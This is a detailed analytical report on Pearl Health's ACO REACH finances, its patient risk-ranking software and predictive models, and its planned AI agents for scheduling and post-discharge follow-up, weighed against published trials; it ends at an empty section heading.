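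CMS also shares very large gains and losses through "risk corridors", bands in which the ACO's percentage falls as the result gets bigger. Until 2025, a Global ACO kept all its savings up to 25% of its final benchmark. It now keeps all savings only up to 10%, and half of anything between 10% and 35%. An ACO that finishes 20% below its final benchmark now keeps 15% of the benchmark instead of the full 20%. Losses work the same way, so an ACO with very large losses now owes less.

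Few ACOs reach a 10% result in either direction. The actuarial firm Milliman estimated that slightly more ACOs would lose savings from the change than would have smaller losses. Pearl told its practices to expect a negligible effect in most cases, which is reasonable given the programme's average. The higher discount affects an ordinary Global ACO more because it applies from the first dollar.

### The quality withhold

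An ACO could cut costs by giving patients too little care, so CMS makes part of the benchmark depend on quality. It holds back 5% of the original benchmark in 2026, up from 2% in 2025, and returns some or all of it according to the ACO's quality score. For the example ACO, CMS holds back $7.2 million.

Pearl's ACOs, like others of the standard type, have four quality measures:

- **Readmissions.** The share of hospital stays that lead to another admission within 30 days of discharge, adjusted for how sick the patients are.
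- **Unplanned admissions.** The rate of unplanned hospital admissions among patients with two or more chronic conditions, per 100 patients per year. Pearl Health's *ACO REACH Quality Measures* describes these as readmissions, but a first admission counts as well.
- **Timely follow-up.** The share of patients who receive follow-up care within the time that clinical guidelines recommend after an emergency visit or hospital stay for one of six conditions: coronary artery disease, high blood pressure, heart failure, diabetes, asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.
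- **Patient experience.** The results of a survey that asks a random sample of patients about matters such as how easily they can get appointments and how well they understand their care plans.

CMS calculates the first three from claims, so practices do not have to send in extra data for them. It compares each ACO's results with those of medical groups outside ACO REACH.

The two admissions measures also overlap with the financial incentive, because when a doctor prevents an admission, the ACO saves the cost of the stay and may improve its quality score. Neither measure would show whether a practice had, for example, delayed a useful operation to save money. The patient survey might detect some such problems, but it is a crude way to judge medical decisions.

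The average quality score for standard and new-entrant ACOs was 80.4% in 2024. If the example ACO scores 80%, it gets back $5.76 million of its withhold and loses the other $1.44 million. The table shows what it would then receive from CMS (+) or owe (−), compared with an ACO that earns back its full withhold.

| Costs compared with the original $144 million benchmark | Global, full earn-back | Professional, full earn-back | Global, 80% earn-back | Professional, 80% earn-back |
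|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% below | +$8.64 million | +$6.12 million | +$7.20 million | +$5.61 million |
| 5% below | +$1.44 million | +$3.60 million | $0 | +$2.88 million |
| 2% below | −$2.88 million | +$1.44 million | −$4.32 million | +$0.72 million |
| Equal | −$5.76 million | $0 | −$7.20 million | −$0.72 million |
| 1% above | −$7.20 million | −$0.72 million | −$8.64 million | −$1.44 million |

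A Global ACO that saves 5% and has a fairly typical quality score of 80% therefore earns nothing. In 2025, the same performance would have earned it about $1.6 million because the discount was lower and the withhold was smaller. The 80% score also raises the savings rate above which a Global ACO earns more than a Professional one, from 7.3% to about 8.3%.

After its first year, an ACO must also show that its quality is improving or remains exceptionally good. If it doesn't, CMS multiplies its score by 0.8, so even a perfect score recovers only four-fifths of the withhold. In 2024, 101 of the 115 ACOs passed this test. CMS uses part of the withheld money that ACOs don't earn back to fund a bonus pool for the best performers, and 49 ACOs received a bonus that year.

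### When CMS settles

An ACO can ask for a provisional settlement about a month after the year ends, which for 2026 is around the end of January 2027. CMS estimates this settlement because many bills from the last weeks of the year have not arrived and the final risk and quality scores are not ready. The final settlement comes about six months later and includes bills that CMS processes up to the end of March.

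With provisional settlement, Pearl could receive its money much sooner than under MSSP, where an ACO may wait 20 months. But the ACO has to pay some of the early payment back if late bills or a poor quality score reduce the final result. For 2025 and 2026, CMS may postpone collecting a provisional loss until the final settlement.

Automatic federal budget cuts can also reduce what an ACO receives. They apply to the savings CMS pays out but not to the losses an ACO repays, so an ACO with equal gains and losses in successive years would lose slightly overall.

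### How MSSP differs

Pearl also has patients in MSSP, which has no discount. New ACOs that start without liability for losses keep up to 40% of savings if the savings pass a minimum rate. ACOs at higher levels of risk can choose to share from the first dollar. CMS reports that in 2026, 82.8% of MSSP ACOs are in the two highest levels, Basic Level E and Enhanced.

| Option | ACO's maximum share of savings | ACO's share of losses | Result if costs are 5% below benchmark | Result if costs are 1% above |
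|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSSP Basic Levels A and B | 40% | none | up to +$2.88 million | $0 |
| MSSP Basic Level E | 50% | 30% | up to +$3.60 million | −$0.43 million |
| MSSP Enhanced | 75% | 40% to 75% | up to +$5.40 million | −$0.58 million to −$1.08 million |
| REACH Professional | 50%, falling in steps | 50%, falling in steps | +$3.60 million | −$0.72 million |
| REACH Global | 100% after the discount | 100% after the discount | +$1.44 million | −$7.20 million |

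The results again use a benchmark of $144 million and assume that the ACO gets full credit for quality. Under these assumptions, Enhanced pays more than Global at any realistic level of savings and costs less when there is a loss. Yet Pearl told its practices that the vast majority of high-performing groups would probably still earn more in Global than in Professional or Enhanced, because the other two split savings with CMS from the first dollar. This explanation omits Global's discount, which gives CMS all savings up to 4% of the benchmark.

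Pearl's prediction could still be right, because the two programmes set benchmarks differently. MSSP bases its benchmark on the three years before an ACO's current agreement, while REACH uses 2017 to 2019. MSSP also has its own rules for regional costs and risk scores. For an ACO that would save 10% in Enhanced, Global would pay more if its benchmark were at least 1.6% higher than Enhanced's. That is possible for some practices, but the published rules don't show how many, because it depends on each practice's history. Pearl's advice on choosing a contract could be valuable for this reason.

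### How Pearl divides the result with its practices

CMS settles with the ACO as a whole, and Pearl then divides the gain or loss between itself and the practices. Pearl says it creates an individual risk pool for "clients of sufficient scale", so that each large group gains or loses according to its own patients' costs and does not have to share its savings with weaker groups.

Suppose the example ACO in the Global option consists of two groups with 5,000 patients each, and each group has a benchmark of $72 million. Group A's costs are 9% below its benchmark and Group B's are 1% below. After the 4% discount, A has earned $3.6 million and B has lost $2.16 million, so CMS pays the ACO the difference, $1.44 million. If the groups share a common pool divided by patient numbers, each would receive $720,000. With individual pools, A would be credited with the full $3.6 million and B would owe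 $2.16 million.

This arrangement should attract groups that expect to do well, but it can leave Pearl with a shortfall. A's pool has a gain of $3.6 million, but CMS has paid only $1.44 million. The remaining $2.16 million has to come from B or Pearl.

Pearl's own income therefore depends on how it splits both gains and losses. If it kept 40% of A's gain ($1.44 million) and covered half of B's loss ($1.08 million), it would finish with $360,000. If it instead covered all of B's loss, it would lose $720,000, even though CMS had paid money to the ACO. These percentages are invented because Pearl has not published the real ones. Kopko has said only that Pearl takes on some of the downside risk.

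Luck also affects a group's result in an individual pool, although Pearl claims the result depends only on the group's own efforts. At the example's average cost, one unexpected $100,000 hospital stay uses up 0.14% of the benchmark for a group of 5,000 patients, but 1.9% for a practice with 360. This is presumably why Pearl reserves individual pools for larger clients. It does not say how large a group must be to qualify, or how it divides results among clients without individual pools.

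Pearl's only published figure on distribution is for 2023, when it says 100% of Pearl Network's shared savings went to participating practices and other providers, and none to infrastructure or redesigning care. But the ACO as a whole made a loss that year, so CMS had no overall gain to pay out. Some groups with good results may still have received money, and Pearl says its high-performing clients earned more than they would have elsewhere. It does not say how much they received, who paid for it, or what share Pearl takes in a profitable year.

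The *Group Network Rules* require practices to use Pearl's software, attend training and meetings, provide night and weekend cover, and work to prevent avoidable hospital admissions. Practices must also leave any conflicting Medicare programme before joining. The rules contain no formula for savings or losses, but they refer to separate agreements between Pearl and each practice, which probably contain the financial terms.

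Those agreements would show whether Pearl charges a fixed fee on top of its share of savings, and whether a practice's losses are capped. They might also show whether Pearl can recover one year's loss from a practice's later gains. Without these terms, a reader could not work out Pearl's revenue or profit, even knowing exactly what CMS had paid each of its ACOs.

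## How the platform picks out patients at risk

To keep costs below the benchmark, a practice has to decide which patients to help first. A doctor with 360 Medicare patients cannot phone all of them every week. Pearl's software ranks the patients, gives a reason for each alert and suggests what to do. Health systems can take the software with a risk contract or buy it on its own, according to Pearl Health's *Unlock margin, stability, and growth in Medicare*.

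### The data that go in

The platform relies heavily on Medicare claims, the bills that doctors and hospitals send to CMS. Claims cover care inside and outside Pearl's network, but they arrive late. *Pillars of Performance*, a help page for Pearl's users, warns that the delay can reach several months, so the platform may list patients as due for a yearly check-up they have already had.

Messages from hospitals are much faster. Many hospitals send an electronic notice when they admit, transfer or discharge a patient, and Pearl passes these on in real time. But Arakali notes in *Discharge Alerts* that the service works only for "covered facilities", so a practice may hear nothing when its patient goes to a hospital that isn't covered. The notices also often arrive without a diagnosis.

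Midway's *What are alerts?* adds doctors' electronic records, lab results and data on patients' social circumstances to the list of sources. Some of these may be fairly new, since Pearl Health's *Signal-Action Framework & Urgency Score* (2023) still listed lab data and prescription fills among the sources Pearl planned to add.

If a patient grows steadily weaker at home without seeing a doctor, little of that decline appears in any of these data. Pearl's ranking partly makes up for this by moving patients up the list the longer they go without a visit.

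### How the ranking works

Pearl calls its measure of priority the Urgency Score. For a patient with no recent hospital visit, the 2023 formula is:

*Urgency = severity × (days since last visit ÷ recommended days between visits)²*

A score of 1 or more turns the patient's symbol red. Severity comes from Medicare's risk score, and Pearl counts any value below 1 as 1. Suppose a doctor should see a patient every 90 days. If severity is 1, the score is 0.25 after 45 days and reaches 1 after 90. If severity is 2, the score reaches 1 after about 64 days.

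A hospital admission, transfer, discharge or emergency visit normally adds 1 to the score, which immediately turns the patient's symbol red. If the practice contacts the patient within 30 days, the symbol changes to pink, then returns to red sooner than usual. If the first contact comes later, the hospital visit no longer affects the score.

Under Pearl's formula, any patient who has not been seen for a year should score at least 1, but in the company's published test, at least one such patient scored 0.04 in September 2023. Pearl did not explain the discrepancy. It may have been an isolated error, since three-quarters of the patients in that group scored above 1.9.

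This part of the platform is simple arithmetic. A US patent examiner took a similar view of Pearl's method of ranking patients, according to IP Author's page tracking the patent application, *Systems and Methods for Managing Patient Care* (2026). The examiner rejected the application partly because a person could carry out the steps mentally or with pen and paper, and treated the machine learning model as a generic tool. The rejection has no bearing on whether the method works.

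Machine learning matters more in the alerts, some of which come from models that predict future hospital use. Pearl now sorts alerts into "Do Now", "Do Next" and "Awareness". The scoring formula may have changed since 2023, but Midway still describes a score based on severity, timing and the likely effect of acting.

| Alert | Basis | When it arrives | Usual priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital discharge or emergency visit | Hospital messages | In real time, from covered facilities | Do Now |
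| Preventable emergency visit predicted | Machine learning model | Start of each month | Do Now |
| Unplanned admission predicted | Machine learning model, for patients with several chronic conditions | Start of each month | Do Now |
| Chronic care management, wellness visit or end-of-life planning | Mostly whether the patient is eligible | As patients become eligible | Do Next or Awareness |

Arakali's *Potential Future Admission Risk (UAMCC) Alerts* tells practices to contact a patient with a predicted admission within two days and arrange an appointment or conversation within 7 to 14 days. Arakali's *Potential Preventable Emergency Department (ED) Risk Alerts* sets the same deadlines for a predicted emergency visit and suggests discussing when to go to hospital and when to see the doctor instead. Because the predictions come out monthly, a patient whose heart failure worsens on the 5th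 may not appear on a list until the next month, unless another alert flags the problem first.

Some alerts also serve a financial purpose. Pearl Health's *How does the Pearl Platform work?* lists a "high priority" wellness visit with a suggested review of the patient's diagnosis codes. The visit may prevent an admission and may also raise the benchmark through risk adjustment.

When staff record what they have done for a patient, the patient's symbol changes colour. Pearl scores the practice on how many of its most urgent alerts have a completed action, and "already scheduled" can count as one. The score measures whether staff respond to alerts and doesn't show whether patients stay out of hospital.

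Pearl Health's *Performance Report* (2024), a sample for "Oyster Regional Medical Center", illustrates the workload. The practice had acted on 38 of 86 alerts for preventable admissions and 63 of 140 for discharges, against a goal of at least 90% for each. It did much better on wellness visits, with 454 of 521. The name suggests that the customer is invented, and the figures may be too. If they are realistic, only about 15% of the alerts a practice like this receives are predictions of admissions and emergency visits, and most of the rest are routine reminders.

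### How accurate the predictions are

Pearl has described three predictive models and tested each on past data to see whether it would have picked out the right patients.

The first model predicts preventable emergency visits over the next 90 days. Pearl Health's *Predicting and Preventing Future ED Visits* (2023) judged nearly a third of its patients' emergency department use to be preventable, a little above the 13% to 27% it quotes from earlier research. In the back-test, the model did 30% to 40% better than a common rule that counts a patient's recent emergency visits. Pearl does not say what "better" means, which could be more visits found or fewer false alarms.

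The second model predicts unplanned admissions among people with several chronic conditions. Pearl Health's *Managing Unplanned Admissions for Patients with Multiple Chronic Conditions* (2023) reports a c-statistic of 0.904. This means that if you pick one patient who later had such an admission and one who did not, the model gives the first a higher score about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

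That is a strong result, but it depends on who was in the test. By definition, people without several chronic conditions cannot have this kind of admission, so including them would improve the result without making the model more useful. Pearl does not say whether it left them out.

A second figure from the same test is closer to how practices use the model. Among the 3% of patients it ranked highest, the model found 175% more admissions than a rule based on past admissions, or 275 for every 100 the rule found. Without the total number of admissions, readers cannot tell what share the model found.

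The third model deals with patients who have just left hospital. Pearl Health's *Enhancing Post-Discharge Care* (2026) explains that the company uses Clinical BERT, a 2019 language model trained on medical text, to turn diagnosis and procedure codes into sets of numbers. Codes with related meanings get similar numbers, which lets the model recognise related illnesses even when doctors have used different codes. For example, CMS counts a fast heartbeat, but not a slow one, among the diagnoses that call for timely follow-up. Pearl's model groups the two together, so it can flag a patient whom the CMS list would miss.

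Pearl says this model was four times as successful as hospital messages alone at finding patients who needed urgent follow-up, with no increase in false positives. Those messages are a fairly weak baseline, because Pearl itself complains that they often lack the diagnosis.

None of these accounts gives the number of patients tested, the share of alerts that were false alarms or the share of hospital visits that the model missed. They also don't show whether accuracy differs by race or income, or whether it has declined as Pearl expanded from small practices to hospital groups. Pearl ran all the tests itself. The models may well be good, but an outside doctor could not use these figures to estimate how many alerts will be correct.

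### Performance Intelligence

The alerts help staff decide which patient to call. Performance Intelligence is meant to help managers see how a whole practice or hospital group is doing. Kopko told Fierce Healthcare in July 2026 that it will let them ask questions in ordinary language. A manager might ask which clinic has the most readmissions for heart failure, and which of those patients have no appointment.

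Duque also used the future tense when he spoke to AlleyWatch, although the article's introduction describes Performance Intelligence as something customers already have. The executives' wording is probably more reliable, and it suggests that in July the alerts and ranked lists were in use but the ordinary-language tool had been promised and not yet released.

Pearl already had simpler products with a similar aim. Its website offered a "Virtual Performance Analyst" that gave managers and care teams priorities suited to their jobs. The 2024 sample report ranked the practice against others in Pearl's network and predicted that it would finish the year 6% to 7% below budget, with $65,400 in shared savings.

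Pearl launched Focus Areas in September 2026, according to a brief summary in the list of recent articles on Pearl Health's *Top 50 Value-Based Care Thinkers Report* page. Focus Areas compares each practice with benchmarks adjusted for how sick its patients are, picks out the most important opportunities, and links them to tasks for staff. This covers part of what Kopko described, but the summary does not mention asking questions in ordinary language. The list runs to November and includes no launch of a product called Performance Intelligence, though some customers may have it without a public announcement.

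Language models in late 2026 are good at turning a question into a database search, so such a tool should be feasible. Its answers will be only as current as the claims data it searches.

### Why a good prediction need not save money

Suppose a model flags 500 of an ACO's 10,000 patients, and 150 of them would have an unplanned hospital stay in the next year if nobody stepped in. Calling the other 350 would prevent no admissions. Many of the 150 stays would happen whatever the doctor did, because of a fall, a cancer or end-stage heart failure. If good primary care could prevent one in five of the 150 stays, the practice would avoid 30 admissions by working with 500 patients.

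Pearl Health's *Proactive Care in Action* puts the average saving at about $16,500 for each admission that Pearl helps prevent. Assume, too, that extra staff time and visits cost $500 for each flagged patient, or $250,000 in total. The result then depends on how many of the 150 admissions are preventable:

| Share of the 150 admissions prevented | Admissions avoided | Savings | Net result after $250,000 of costs |
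|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6 | $99,000 | −$151,000 |
| 10% | 15 | $247,500 | −$2,500 |
| 20% | 30 | $495,000 | +$245,000 |
| 30% | 45 | $742,500 | +$492,500 |

The model is equally accurate in every row. The rows differ in whether the practice can do anything useful with the list. A more accurate model that found 200 future admissions would also help, but only if the extra patients were as easy to treat. They might not be, because the patients whose admissions are easiest to predict are often the sickest, and a phone call may come too late for them.

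Even the $245,000 gain is only 0.17% of the $144 million benchmark in the earlier example, and an ACO in the Global option must save 4% before it earns anything. Predicting admissions can therefore contribute only a small part of such an ACO's success. The ACO also needs a favourable benchmark or other savings, such as those from shorter stays in nursing facilities.

The example also shows why stories about individual patients are weak evidence. Pearl describes "Jane", an 81-year-old with heart failure and diabetes, who stayed out of hospital after an alert led her doctor to act. The doctor may have prevented an admission, but 350 of the 500 flagged patients in the example would have stayed out of hospital anyway, and any of them could have been presented as a similar success.

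### The Camden trial and regression to the mean

People often enter programmes for high-risk patients just after an unusually bad period. Some then improve without any help, because a broken hip heals or an infection clears up. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It makes almost any such programme look successful if patients are compared only with themselves before and after.

The best-known demonstration comes from the Camden Coalition, a New Jersey organisation famous for finding people who were often in hospital and giving them intensive help. *Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou, Taubman and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial of its programme in 800 patients who had been admitted to hospital at least twice in six months and had at least two chronic conditions. Half received the usual care. The others also had a team of nurses, social workers and community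 health workers who visited them at home, went with them to appointments and helped them manage their medicines.

Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3% of patients in the programme and 61.7% of the control group were readmitted, so the programme made no detectable difference. In a before-and-after comparison of its patients alone, the programme would have appeared to cut admissions by 38 percentage points, but admissions in the control group fell by a similar amount.

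Pearl's staff know this problem from their financial forecasts. Pearl Health's *Applied Mean Reversion Effects on Historic Performance* (2026) uses data from 2021 to 2024 to show that practices with unusually high or low costs tend to move back towards the average. The effect was strong for practices with fewer than 100 patients and almost absent above 5,000. The same reasoning applies to Pearl's claim that readmissions fell by 17% between 2023 and 2025 among clients who used its platform consistently. Pearl describes no control group for that figure, and clients who use the platform consistently may also be better run.

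Pearl's alerts could still work despite Camden's result. Camden's patients were mostly younger than Pearl's, and many had problems such as addiction or unstable housing that a medical team could not easily fix. Pearl also uses its models to look for people before they become frequent hospital patients, when there may be more to prevent. But Pearl's suggested actions are much less intensive than Camden's, often just a call and an appointment, which makes them cheap but also likely to have a smaller effect on each patient.

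The trial is also relevant to whether quick follow-up after discharge reduces readmissions. Pearl cites a 2015 study by Jackson and colleagues, who found that readmission rates were 19.1 percentage points lower among high-risk Medicaid patients who had follow-up within 14 days. Some of that gap may exist because patients well enough to keep an appointment are less likely to return to hospital anyway. In a later analysis of the Camden trial, Finkelstein and colleagues (2024) found that the programme raised the share of patients who saw a doctor within 14 days by about 15 percentage points.

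If follow-up really lowered a patient's chance of readmission by 19 points, the increase in follow-up would have cut Camden's overall readmission rate by only about 3 points, a change the trial was too small to detect. Follow-up may therefore help, but getting somewhat more patients to an appointment will not greatly reduce an ACO's costs.

### Trials of risk prediction in ordinary care

A Welsh trial is closer to Pearl's approach because it tested giving family doctors software that ranks their patients by risk. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks and colleagues, 2018) covers about 230,000 patients at 32 practices, which received the software at randomly chosen times. Emergency admissions rose by about 1%, emergency department visits by 3%, and costs by £76 per patient.

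One plausible explanation is that doctors who look harder for illness find more of it, and some of it needs hospital treatment. This could happen in Pearl's practices too. But the Welsh doctors had less reason than Pearl's to reduce hospital use, since they did not share in savings on their patients' total costs. Pearl's alerts also come with more specific instructions.

A large trial in California had a better result. *Effect of Social Needs Case Management on Hospital Use Among Adult Medicaid Beneficiaries* (Brown, Hernandez, Levin and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of about 58,000 adults in Contra Costa County whose data suggested a high risk of needing hospital care. The county offered a randomly chosen group a year of help from case managers with problems such as housing, food and transport. That group had 11% fewer hospital admissions than the control group, though its emergency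 department use was not clearly lower.

So risk prediction can be part of a programme that works. But the Contra Costa trial tested case management against no case management in people already judged to be at high risk, so it was more a test of case management than of the model. Pearl's patients are mostly older, and its alerts do not come with a case manager. A practice with its own care managers could expect more from Pearl's list than one where a busy receptionist makes the calls.

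Pearl could fairly easily test its models directly. It could show the monthly predictions to some practices immediately and to others six months later, choosing at random which practices go first, and then compare the two groups' admissions. With about 250,000 patients, the test could detect much smaller effects than the Camden trial could.

### When cost stands in for need

An accurate model can also direct help to the wrong people if it predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

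The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost less than care for equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to it. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Correcting the gap would have raised the Black share of that group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

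The researchers worked with the algorithm's maker to change what it predicted to a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. Since May 2025, a federal rule from 2024 has required providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify care tools that use factors such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule might not catch every case like the one in 2019, because that algorithm did not use race.

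Pearl's main models predict admissions and emergency visits, not cost, which avoids the most obvious form of the problem. But cost still enters the ranking through the severity part of the 2023 formula, which is Medicare's risk score. CMS designed that score to predict spending. Patients who have had little care tend to have fewer diagnoses on record, so they may look healthier than they are. Kopko also said that the software highlights patients who are "driving expenses" (SiliconANGLE, *Pearl Health, which uses data science to power value-based healthcare, raises $75M*, 2023).

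Two features of the formula reduce the danger. A low risk score cannot push patients down the list, because Pearl treats any severity below 1 as 1. Urgency also rises with the time since the last visit, which moves people who rarely see a doctor up the list.

The gap is harder to close for the predictive alerts, which rely on a patient's history of care. *How alerts are prioritized* explains that the platform may show "No Action Currently Identified" because the patient is healthy, the current algorithms do not capture the patient's needs, or there is too little data. A practice that reads the label as a sign of good health could overlook some of the patients who most need a call.

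## How AI agents would handle scheduling and follow-up

Pearl Health's platform picks out patients who need attention, and practice staff do most of the work of contacting them. Pearl wants AI agents, programs that can carry out several steps on their own, to take over some of this work, which it calls Care Orchestration. Its examples are scheduling annual wellness visits, following up after patients leave the hospital, and contacting patients about care management.

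In its review of 2025, Pearl Health reported that care teams took 163,546 actions on the platform, including 15,989 newly scheduled wellness visits and 18,665 post-discharge visits. If each action took 15 minutes, counting unanswered calls, they would take about 41,000 hours, or a year's work for 20 full-time employees. At $35 an hour, that labor would cost $1.4 million a year across the whole network. Agents that only replaced this work would save little compared with $3.6 billion of medical spend. They would be worth much more if they reached patients whom nobody calls now and those calls prevented hospital stays.

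### Whether the agents have launched

Pearl's July 2026 announcement described the agents as still in development. On the same day, Pennic called them autonomous and wrote that they schedule wellness visits "without human coordinator intervention", but named no customer using them and gave no number of calls. The article also called the visits mandatory, though patients can skip them. Duque told AlleyWatch in the present tense that Care Orchestration automates this work, which adds to the confusion about whether the agents are already in use.

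None of the articles Pearl Health lists through November 2026 announces the launch of its AI agents. Some customers may be testing them privately, but there is no public evidence that the agents book visits or call patients without staff.

In an article on automation, Pearl Health (2025) outlined a plan for software to move from suggesting actions to carrying them out "with human oversight". Clinicians would be able to see what the software was doing and intervene. Pearl has not explained who would supervise the agents or when an agent would have to hand a patient over to a person.

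The table separates what Pearl has described from what an agent would probably also need to do. Pearl's current deadlines are for practice staff, and the agents would presumably have to meet the same deadlines.

| Task | Described by Pearl | Inferred steps | When a person should take over (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual wellness visit | Find patients who are due, suggest conditions to review, automate scheduling | Text or call, confirm identity, explain the visit, book a slot, send a reminder | The patient mentions symptoms, seems confused or asks for a person |
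| Hospital discharge | Detect the discharge, make contact within two days, arrange a visit within 7 to 14 days, adapt to each health system's procedures | Ask about symptoms, medicines and help at home, then alert a nurse if needed | There is a warning sign, a question about medicines or no answer |
| Care management | Find patients with several chronic conditions, automate outreach | Explain the service and its cost, record the answer, pass the patient to a care manager | The patient wants to join, asks about treatment or may not understand |

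### Annual wellness visits

Medicare pays for an annual wellness visit, at which a clinician reviews a patient's health risks and writes a prevention plan. At the start of each month, the platform flags patients who are due for this visit, according to Arakali in *Annual Wellness Visit (AWV) Alerts*. It also flags patients with chronic conditions that no doctor has coded that year.

Pearl has not published its booking sequence, but ActiumHealth, which sells a similar product, describes one. ActiumHealth's system texts the patient first. If the patient doesn't reply, an AI voice agent calls, checks the patient's identity and books a slot directly in the schedule. Pearl's agents would need the same access to each practice's calendar. Without it, they could only pass requests to a receptionist to book.

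In a sample phone script from NACHC (2022), an association of community health centres, a human caller offers to fit the wellness visit into an appointment the patient already has, which saves a trip. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), staff may also phone patients to help them complete the health questionnaire, according to UCSF's *Medicare Annual Wellness Visits*.

The simplest failure is a wrong phone number. Aledade's *Patient Outreach for Scheduling Support* combines calls with texts and a mailed letter for some patients, which gives the practice another way to reach them. Claims can also arrive late, so an agent might book a patient for a visit they already had last month, and Medicare would normally refuse to pay for the second one.

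Patients may also misunderstand what the wellness visit covers. It is free, but it is not a full physical exam, and a patient who asks the doctor to treat a sore knee at the same appointment may get a bill. A good agent would explain this before booking.

The evidence that these visits improve health is weak. In a guide encouraging practices to offer them, UCHealth (2022) acknowledges that multiple studies found no link with better outcomes. It still values the visits for building trust and catching up on screening.

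One of the largest studies, *Association of Medicare's Annual Wellness Visit With Cancer Screening, Referrals, Utilization, and Spending* (Ganguli et al., 2019), used 17.8 million patient-years of Medicare data to compare practices that adopted annual wellness visits with practices that did not. Adopters seemed to do slightly better on screening and emergency visits, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for trends that began before Medicare introduced the visits.

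*Medicare Annual Wellness Visit Association With Healthcare Quality and Costs* (Beckman et al., 2019) was more positive. Among 8,917 patients in two ACOs, costs were 5.7% lower in the 11 months after a visit. Several of the researchers worked for Aledade, which helps practices provide these visits. Patients who attend a check-up may also be better organised or have more help at home than those who don't. The larger study is more convincing because it compared whole practices and accounted for earlier trends.

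An ACO can gain financially even if the visits don't improve patients' health. Midway tells practices that wellness visits are "the key to properly capturing existing diagnoses", which help determine the benchmark. Suppose 1,000 extra visits cost $130,000, or $130 each, and doctors record a previously undocumented illness for 100 of those patients. If each diagnosis adds 20% to an expected cost of $12,400, the yearly average implied by Pearl's February figures, the benchmark rises by $248,000.

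To judge wellness visit agents fairly, Pearl would therefore need to report changes in hospital use separately from changes in the benchmark.

### Follow-up after hospital

Speed matters more after a hospital stay, when a patient may have new medicines and unclear instructions. Arakali gives practices the same deadlines as for a predicted admission, starting with contact within two days. Midway explains in *Outreach Dates and Appointment Deadlines on Do Now Alerts* that the platform counts only business days, so staff have until Tuesday to act on a Friday alert. An agent could call on Saturday if a nurse was available to handle any problem it found.

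To meet CMS's timely follow-up measure, the visit must take place, and the practice must bill for it, within the time allowed for the patient's condition, as Midway points out in *Timely Follow-Up Alerts*. Besides booking appointments, an agent would therefore have to check whether the patient had transport and rebook missed visits.

The most dangerous mistake an agent could make is to miss a warning sign. A patient with heart failure may say she is "a bit tired" and not mention that she has gained five pounds in three days. Suppose an agent calls 1,000 patients, 50 of whom need urgent help. If it recognises 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the others, it refers 140 patients to a nurse and misses five who need urgent help. The nurse has 860 fewer calls to make, but whether missing five patients is acceptable depends on how many a nurse would have missed.

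Medicare's payment rules also limit what an agent can do alone. For transitional care management, a service that Medicare pays for after discharge, the doctor or clinical staff must contact the patient within two business days. An AI call would probably not count, so a practice that relied on one could lose the fee.

Estimates of the benefit of quick follow-up vary widely. Pearl claims on its help pages that it can cut readmissions by as much as 4.7%, but doesn't say whether this means 4.7% of readmissions or 4.7 percentage points. If 160 of every 1,000 discharged patients normally return, the first would mean up to about eight fewer readmissions and the second up to 47. At Pearl's figure of $16,500 per readmission, the maximum saving would be about $124,000 or $776,000.

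Pearl Health's *Revolutionizing Post-Discharge Care With Transitional Care Management* found that most savings among its practices' patients came from shorter stays in skilled nursing facilities, with a smaller share from lower hospital spending. This is surprising for a service built around contacting patients after they go home. Selection may explain this, because patients who spend weeks in a nursing facility have less chance to receive the service during the 90 days that Pearl studied. If so, an agent that made more calls would not produce the same savings.

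UC San Diego Health (2025) linked fewer avoidable readmissions to a clinic that sees moderate- and high-risk patients by video within a week of discharge. Clinicians provide the care in that programme, and an agent could only help fill their appointments. The Camden trial is another reason for caution, because its programme got more patients to a doctor quickly without reducing readmissions.

The best test of automated follow-up comes from the University of Pennsylvania, where practices sent patients regular texts for 30 days after discharge and staff called those who asked for help. In an early comparison of two practices, Bressman and colleagues (2022) found that the programme cut the odds of a return to hospital or the emergency department by 41%. Their later randomized trial of more than 4,700 patients, *Automated Text Message-Based Program and Use of Acute Health Care Resources After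 Hospital Discharge* (2024), found no significant reduction.

A voice agent can ask better questions than a simple text programme, so Pearl's agents might work better. But the first Pennsylvania study looked much more persuasive than anything Pearl has published about automated calls, and that study's result did not hold up. Pearl would need a randomized trial to show that its agents prevent readmissions.

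### Care management outreach

Care management is regular support between visits for people with several long-term illnesses. A care manager might check a patient's medicines, arrange a specialist appointment or notice that the patient has stopped eating properly. Pearl flags patients who may qualify and says agents will automate outreach, but it has not said whether the agents would only invite patients to join or also make the monthly care management calls.

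Inviting patients to enroll in chronic care management is easier to automate, but Medicare requires their consent, and patients without supplemental insurance usually pay 20% of the fee. An agent that rushed the explanation could enroll people who didn't understand that they would be billed. A practice can charge for the basic monthly service only after clinical staff have spent at least 20 minutes on the patient's care, and an agent's time would presumably not count.

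Patients who don't answer are another difficulty. Staff can now dismiss an alert when a patient declines care, cannot be reached or has left the practice, according to Pearl Health's *From Insight to Impact*. An agent that automatically dismissed alerts after three failed calls could drop patients who are deaf, homeless or in hospital. A person should review such cases before the practice stops trying to reach them.

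Medicare has already tested whether this sort of support saves money. *Effects of Care Coordination on Hospitalization, Quality of Care, and Health Care Expenditures Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Peikes and colleagues, 2009) reports randomized trials of 15 programmes with about 18,000 patients. Thirteen had no significant effect on hospital admissions, and none produced net savings. The researchers thought programmes were more likely to succeed if care managers often met patients in person.

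Those programmes relied mainly on nurses, whose salaries made it hard to save money. AI calls would be far cheaper, so they could cover their cost with a smaller effect. But an agent can't meet patients in person, and nurses' calls usually did not work, so Pearl should not assume that cheaper calls will work.

### What AI agents have achieved with patients

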